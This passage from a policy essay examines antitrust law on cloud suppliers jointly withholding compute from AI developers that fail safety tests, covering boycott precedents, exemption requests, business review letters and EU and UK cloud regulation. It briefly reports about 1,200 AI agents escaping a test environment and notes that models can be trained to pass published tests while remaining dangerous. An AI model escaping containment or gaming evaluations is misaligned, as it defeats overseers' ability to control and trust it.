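A developer that loses one supplier can turn to another. In an earlier example, a second supplier with spare chips cut the developer's loss from $4 billion to $1 billion, which left the threat of withdrawal only a quarter as strong. If the two suppliers agreed that neither would serve a developer that had broken the condition, the developer would again face the full $4 billion loss.

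The best argument for joint safety conditions is that, without an agreement, a careful supplier loses business to a careless one and the dangerous model's developer still gets chips. But an agreement also makes mistakes more expensive. If each compliant developer faces a 2% chance of wrongful withdrawal, its expected cost rises from $20 million to $80 million. Suppliers that can enforce a test together can also use the same arrangement to enforce a higher price.

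American courts call a joint refusal to deal a group boycott and have often treated it as automatically illegal. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), a San Francisco shop complained that a larger neighbour had persuaded appliance makers not to supply it. The Supreme Court let the case proceed even though the loss of one small shop would hardly affect the market. In 1985 the Court limited automatic illegality mainly to groups that have market power or control something competitors need. Cloud providers that together own most of the world's AI compute would fit that description.

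The condition challenged in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) closely resembles a shared safety condition for compute. An industry association tested gas burners for safety and durability, and gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without its seal of approval. Radiant Burners said that its product was safer than some that had passed, and that its competitors influenced the tests. The Supreme Court ruled that this, if true, was an illegal boycott. Cloud providers that together refused to supply compute for AI models without a shared safety approval could easily face the same complaint.

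A fair process would help cloud providers defend safety conditions they set together. In *Allied Tube* (1988), steel companies recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The US Supreme Court refused to shield Allied Tube, the largest of these companies, from antitrust law, but it also recognised that private safety standards can benefit competition if the process prevents members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. Cloud providers could let an independent body write the test and keep their own representatives out of individual decisions.

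In the US, the safest approach is for each supplier to decide separately to require the same published test, because parallel decisions alone are not illegal. But courts can infer an agreement from circumstances. The Legal 500 reports that in July 2026 an appeals court revived a case against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly fed confidential data into the same pricing software, each knowing that the others did so. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas a year earlier. Cloud providers that pooled confidential records to catch developers splitting a training run would have a better reason for sharing data, but they should still expect questions about what else they discussed.

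The EU has approved at least one joint restriction with a public purpose. In 2000 the European Commission cleared an agreement by nearly all of Europe's washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient machines. The Commission counted the benefit to the environment as well as the savings on electricity bills. The agreement removed a type of product but did not cut anyone off from supplies, so it only partly supports allowing a joint refusal to rent out chips.

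### The request for an exemption

Developers have asked for more freedom to act together. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined the call the same day. Amodei cited a July incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, most running an internal OpenAI model, escaped a test environment.

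Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies' request to Congress and regulators as one for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Two developers that tell each other how an agent escaped are sharing technical information, but if they agree to release nothing for six months, they are restricting output. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver merely to talk about safety.

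The request had some support in Congress, where senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The Trump administration's competition officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading developers wanted protection from new competitors (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). He said this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set AI policy. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He promised a meeting to any developer with a specific concern, though he also thought existing law could accommodate safety work.

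Critics of big technology companies mostly agreed with Ferguson. Lina Khan, his predecessor, said existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

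A slowdown could plausibly protect leading developers from competition, but that depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders do, smaller developers get time to catch up. The leaders gain protection if regulation holds back everyone else too, or if suppliers refuse to serve developers that have not joined. An exemption from competition law could prevent such refusals by excluding any agreement to withhold chips or money from outsiders. But then a developer that wanted to keep racing could do so, and the slowdown might collapse.

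A private lawsuit shows why companies want more than friendly statements from officials. On 18 September, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Public support for the same idea is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, but even a weak case is a worry because successful plaintiffs in such cases can collect three times their losses.

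Google and SpaceX also supply Anthropic with compute. If either used its contract to hold Anthropic to a common timetable, the plaintiffs would have much better evidence. It would also be hard to tell whether a supplier had imposed a safety condition or competitors had fixed the pace of development.

### Guidance, safe harbours and exemptions

Antitrust agencies could issue guidance on conduct they would not challenge. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they didn't share prices or business plans. Woodward has suggested that statement as a possible template. It fits reports of dangerous incidents or weaknesses in AI models well, but Mondaq argues that it doesn't settle whether competitors can agree on release dates or the pace of development.

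A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. The department relaunched these letters in July 2026 and withdrew one from 1987 a month later (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). That letter had lasted 39 years, so the risk of withdrawal may be modest. A bigger weakness is that customers and states can still sue despite guidance or a letter, although courts may find the agencies' view persuasive.

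A statutory safe harbour gives firmer protection to companies that stay within set limits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already reduces the damages that members of a registered research venture might owe, and requires courts to judge the venture under the rule of reason. Holland & Knight warns that existing laws of this kind only partly protect a pacing agreement. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller nonetheless thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

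Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's collection opposed a full exemption but wanted guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Others doubted that Congress could write a law that would still make sense after the technology changed.

They are probably right that guidance should be enough for ordinary safety work. But given *Radiant Burners*, guidance seems unlikely to protect a joint refusal to supply compute. Congress would need to legislate that protection, and could keep it narrow. Suppliers would get it only if an independent body had found a serious breach, an official had attended their discussions, and the refusal ended once the developer fixed the problem. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason not to let the official choose which developer is refused compute. The law could also expire after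 two years. There is some precedent for such a law, since during the COVID-19 pandemic the government let medical suppliers coordinate under official supervision and gave them a defence against antitrust claims.

Congress could also require every supplier to apply the test. The suppliers would then be obeying a law and would not need to agree with one another on anything.

### Keeping the condition but reducing the leverage

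Several remedies would let a supplier insist on safety while making it harder to abuse the developer's dependence. None is free of problems.

The easiest option is for the supplier to publish in advance the test a developer must pass and apply it to everyone, including its own models. This would satisfy much of what the EU court required of FIFA and UEFA. The main objection is that developers will train their models to pass the published test, but the models will remain dangerous in other ways. To make this harder, an evaluator could keep some of the test questions secret and change them regularly, as long as everyone faced the same standard.

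An independent appeal would protect a developer from a supplier that had misjudged or invented a breach. In the skating case, the EU court objected that the union's compulsory arbitration did not allow proper review of competition law questions. But if the supplier has to wait for the appeal to be decided, a dangerous model may run for months, while a small developer that is cut off immediately may go bankrupt before it wins. A reasonable compromise is to let the supplier suspend the disputed model at once, but require it to keep serving the developer's other work and require the appeal to be decided within 30 days.

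A 90-day notice period gives the developer time to find other chips and makes hold-up harder, but it is far too long if a model is attacking hospitals. An exception for emergencies would solve that, but a supplier might invoke it when there is no emergency. The supplier could be required to pay compensation if the appeal body later found that the exception didn't apply, though this might make it too hesitant to act when the danger is real.

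The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. They can't be required to give more than two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. From January 2027 providers can't charge for switching, though they may still impose early termination penalties. The Act helps a start-up that has stored a lot of data with one provider. It does much less for Anthropic, whose American contracts it probably doesn't cover, and it can't help any customer switch if other providers have no chips available. Where the Act does make switching easier, it also weakens a supplier's threat to withdraw compute over safety.

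Neutrality duties would require cloud providers to serve all developers on equal terms, somewhat as railways and telephone companies have had to. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed such rules in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. A simple duty to serve everyone would force providers to supply reckless developers, so it would need an exception for those that fail the published test. It also wouldn't determine who should get chips when there are too few. Providers could ration them by price, by lottery or in order of arrival, but each method favours some developers over others.

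Separation is the most drastic remedy. If Amazon and Google had to split their cloud businesses from their AI models, the cloud companies would no longer gain by using a safety condition against a competing developer. But Google designs its chips and models together, and a split might make both worse. An independent cloud company might also know less about testing models. Courts are reluctant to order break-ups even after finding a violation. According to The Legal 500, a federal judge refused in September 2026 to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although she had ruled that Google illegally monopolised part of the market. She instead ordered changes in its conduct and six years of monitoring.

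Published criteria with a quick appeal seem to be the best place to start, because they reduce abuse without making it easier for a careless developer to ignore the condition. Switching rights and separation do more for competition in general, but they weaken the pressure suppliers can put on developers, so a government that adopted them would need its own safety rules to replace some of it.

### Where the authorities stood in late 2026

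The EU was closest to imposing new duties on cloud providers. In a June press release, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the European Commission took the preliminary view that the two companies' clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act. This law restricts how the largest digital platforms, or "gatekeepers", treat other businesses. Neither cloud meets the law's numerical thresholds, but the Commission pointed to high switching costs and said that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of provider.

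The final decision was still pending, and two people familiar with the matter expected it within weeks, according to UA.News' *EU may designate Amazon and Microsoft cloud services as gatekeepers*. They said the companies would face requirements beyond the existing limits on self-preferencing and duties on data portability, but gave no details. If designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply. The Commission is separately studying whether the law's current duties suit cloud services. Amazon has argued that the European market is already competitive, and Microsoft points to Google's growth.

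Britain chose a gentler approach. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the UK cloud market and that customers very rarely switched (Mondaq, *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*). The group recommended investigations that could have led to binding rules, but in March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary commitments instead. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) says the decision prompted debate about whether the CMA was doing enough.

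Under those commitments, customers who leave pay no data transfer fees for at least 180 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority published commitments by Amazon Web Services and Microsoft*. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped the fees and connected their data centres to Google's. The CMA wanted further changes and had not ruled out a full investigation. It plans another update in spring 2027.

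The CMA has also proposed special rules for Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. These could indirectly affect cloud services because, as Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains, the CMA could act on Microsoft's terms for licensing its software for use on competing clouds. Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and says its products work with other companies' services.

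The US has no equivalent of the Digital Markets Act and relies mainly on individual cases. Under the previous administration, the FTC opened an investigation into Microsoft's licensing. The agency's staff study of the AI partnerships led to no new rules. American officials were still considering guidance on safety cooperation. Europe's top antitrust enforcer argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A European exemption for a joint slowdown therefore looks unlikely.
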